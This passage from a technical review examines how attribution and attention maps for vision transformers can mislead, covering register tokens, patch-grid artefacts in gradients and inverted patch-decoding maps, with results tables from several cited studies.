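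Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP, the best earlier version, on three sizes of DeiT. They measured accuracy as they deleted pixels, first starting with the least relevant and then with the most relevant. They also measured the overlap between the maps and outlines of the objects. Each cell gives AttnLRP first and the new method second:

| Network | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with outline, % |
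|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 43.8 / 50.1 | 2.8 / 3.6 | 52.9 / 55.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 50.7 / 53.5 | 10.5 / 9.1 | 50.0 / 51.7 |
| DeiT-Base | 52.2 / 55.0 | 10.8 / 9.9 | 50.1 / 51.4 |

These results are for maps of the predicted class. For maps of the true class, the new method was also worse on DeiT-Base when the most relevant pixels were removed first. It therefore seems better at identifying unimportant pixels than at ranking the most important ones.

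The overlap is weaker evidence because it favours maps that fill the outline. In the example maps, the relevance of the position codes covered whole animals, while AttnLRP marked a few patches, which may have been all the network needed.

The method has been tried on photographs and text, but composite images could test its central claim more directly. In one dataset, the label could be whether the same square appears at the top or the bottom. In another, the label could be the object's shape, with its position chosen at random. The position codes should receive a larger share of the relevance in the first dataset.

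### Background patches as storage

Some transformers use the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in attention maps, often on plain background. In the largest DINOv2 network, about 2% of the tokens were outliers, with a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. The outliers mostly belonged to patches that looked like their neighbours.

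Darcet and colleagues found that these tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, and more about the rest of the image. A linear model correctly predicted the exact position of an ordinary token 42% of the time, but that of an outlier only 23% of the time. Outliers were also less useful for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But on a collection of aircraft photographs, a classifier given a single outlier token identified the image correctly 79% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary token.

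In a composite image, information about the object can therefore end up in a token outside the mask. If an attention map marks this token, it correctly shows where the class token gets its information, but a viewer will wrongly conclude that the background pixels there mattered. Flat backgrounds are otherwise the easiest test, but they may be the most affected because all their patches look alike.

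Darcet and colleagues propose removing these artefacts by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The network can store its information in the registers, which are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The object-locating algorithm's success rate rose from 35% to 55% with DINOv2, but fell from 39% to 37% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

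In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main results for DINOv2 but also found exceptions. Darcet and colleagues had linked the high-norm outliers in DINOv2 to large networks, but some small networks of other types had them too. In one DINOv2 network, the attention map had a bright spot where the token's norm was normal, so looking for large norms can miss the problem. In Swin transformers, which compute attention within small windows, high-norm tokens instead clustered on meaningful parts of the image and were slightly better than other tokens for reconstructing pixels.

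In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that the storage location is arbitrary. In one OpenCLIP network, they found that fewer than ten units in a single layer were consistently very active at the outliers. By changing the activity of a small set of such units, they could move the outliers to any patch they chose, or into an empty extra token, without retraining. With the extra token, DINOv2's attention maps became clean and its accuracy stayed at 86.3%. When they switched the units off in OpenCLIP instead, accuracy dropped by about 20%, which shows that the network needs the stored information.

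An experimenter can test a background patch that is bright in the map by replacing its pixels in the input with a different piece of background. If the score stays the same, the model probably used the patch only for storage.

The extra layer from Yang and colleagues raised the success rate of the object-locating algorithm from 38% to 56% even for a DINOv2 network with registers, so other artefacts must have remained. Registers may hold different information from the outliers they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that registers were more closely related to high-level concepts, and outliers more often to structure or texture.

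### The patch grid in gradients

Gradient maps avoid the storage problem, but they can show the borders between patches. Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so its gradient has to pass through that patch's token:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = E^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial t_i}$$

Two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, so the map can change abruptly between them. In most convolutional networks, neighbouring units share many of their input pixels, which makes such changes less likely.

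Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, saw this grid when they compared a vision transformer with two ResNets. Their maps show which pixels of a training image influenced the prediction for a test image, but they also rely on gradients with respect to pixels. The transformer's maps were consistently and visibly divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches, often with nearly uniform values inside each patch. Bacha and George observed this in example maps and did not measure how strong the grid is.

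Bacha and George conclude that the patch size limits the map's resolution. The formula doesn't impose this limit, because $E^\top$ can produce different values for different pixels in a patch. If the values are uniform within each patch, the maps have the same difficulty with small objects as Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

SmoothGrad did not remove the grid, because the patch borders stay in the same place in every noisy copy. Averaging maps from copies of the image shifted by a few pixels, after moving each map back, should work better because the borders then fall in different places, though the average would lose some sharpness. Scoring whole patches instead of pixels, as with other coarse maps, also avoids the problem.

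### Reading a class from each patch

Patch decoding is a faster way to make a map. It applies the classifier, which normally takes only the class token as input, to each patch's token and records the score for the correct class. If each token represents its own patch, patches on the object should score higher than patches on the background.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether this is true. For each image, they averaged the scores over the object's patches and over the background's patches, then calculated

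$$\mathcal A = \text{share of images with } S_{\text{object}} > S_{\text{background}}$$

They call a network aligned if $\mathcal A$ is at least two thirds, inverted if $\mathcal A$ is below one third, and unexplainable otherwise.

On photographs, 19 of 25 classifiers were aligned, most of them with $\mathcal A$ above 90%. Four were inverted, including DeiT-Small, which had an $\mathcal A$ of 1.4% although it classified 90.6% of the images correctly. The larger DeiT-Base had an $\mathcal A$ of 92.2%. All 41 networks trained to match images with captions, including CLIP, were inverted, so their maps usually marked the background.

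Adding registers raised $\mathcal A$ from 75.6% to 96.8% for the largest DINOv2 network but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% for the second largest, so information stored in background patches does not explain the difference.

To find out what does make a difference, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on composite images. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels, with one 8 by 8 pixel object at a random position in random noise that was independent of the object. For the classifiers, each of the 10 or 20 classes had its own average pattern, and each object was a random variation on its class's pattern. The transformers split each image into 100 patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

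The most important setting was the ratio of the object's variation to the noise:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of the object's pixels}}{\text{average variance of the background's pixels}}}$$

A low ratio means a loud background. Schaffer and colleagues trained 198 classifiers, three for each combination of settings. They also trained 232 usable pairs of networks to match images with lists of numbers that stood in for captions. The object and its list came from the same hidden variables, plus separate noise. The typical results were:

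| Ratio of object to background | Classifiers | Image–caption networks |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1 (loud background) | aligned | inverted |
| Near 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| Far above 1 (faint background) | inverted | inverted |

Almost all the classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy when the ratio was far from 1, so the inverted maps did not mean that training had failed. The maps tended to be inverted when the background was faint, which is surprising because the object is then easiest to see.

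The ratio only made an outcome more likely, since networks trained on the same kind of data from different random starting points sometimes ended up in different groups. For one setting of the image–caption task, three runs produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable network.

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a single-layer transformer can compute the best possible classifier with any of the three kinds of map. A simplified version shows why. Suppose patch $n$ provides evidence $s_n$ for the class, and the network stores it in the patch's token as $s_n/\alpha$. Attention multiplies the stored values by $\alpha$, adds them up and gives the sum to every token. The class token starts at zero, so the decoded scores are

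$$S_{\text{class token}} = \sum_m s_m, \qquad S_n = \frac{s_n}{\alpha} + \sum_m s_m$$

Let the object provide evidence of 6 and the background none:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | 6 | 6.06 | 6 |

The network's output is the same in each case, so training does not favour any value of $\alpha$. The proof shows that all three outcomes are possible, but not which one a real network will reach.

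The example also shows why the result does not apply to every attribution method. The class token's score depends on the evidence in the same way for every $\alpha$, so the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion would each give the same map for all three networks. Schaffer and colleagues studied only patch decoding and left gradient-based methods for future work.

They conclude that each model must be checked to verify that the decoded patches match the image. Composite images suit this check well, but it should cover each class separately. In the second-to-last layer of one DINOv2 network, animals were inverted and other objects were unexplainable.

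Even a high $\mathcal A$ does not prove that each patch's score is local evidence. Attention might spread information from a dog's head to all the dog's patches, which would raise the score of the legs as well. One could test for this by replacing the head and checking whether the decoded score of the legs also changes.

### Which results include transformers

Much of the evidence from composite images comes from convolutional networks alone, including the results from BAM, AttributionLab, the traffic signs and the watermarks on cats and dogs. *XAI-TRIS* and BlockMNIST also tested simpler networks, but no transformers.

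The "Where's Waldo?" test included Swin-Tiny as one of its four networks, but Swin-Tiny is a poor substitute for a standard vision transformer here because Swin networks handle background patches differently. FunnyBirds included a standard vision transformer as one of its three networks. *BEAM* used transformers with hand-set weights, and Schaffer and colleagues trained theirs on composite images.

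Grad-CAM's results are the least certain to carry over to transformers. It had few false positives in BAM, but it uses a late layer, whose cells in a ResNet still roughly match places in the image. In a transformer trained to name the object, a patch of empty background might hold information about the object, and Grad-CAM could mark that patch. Repeating BAM with transformers, with and without registers, would show how often this happens.
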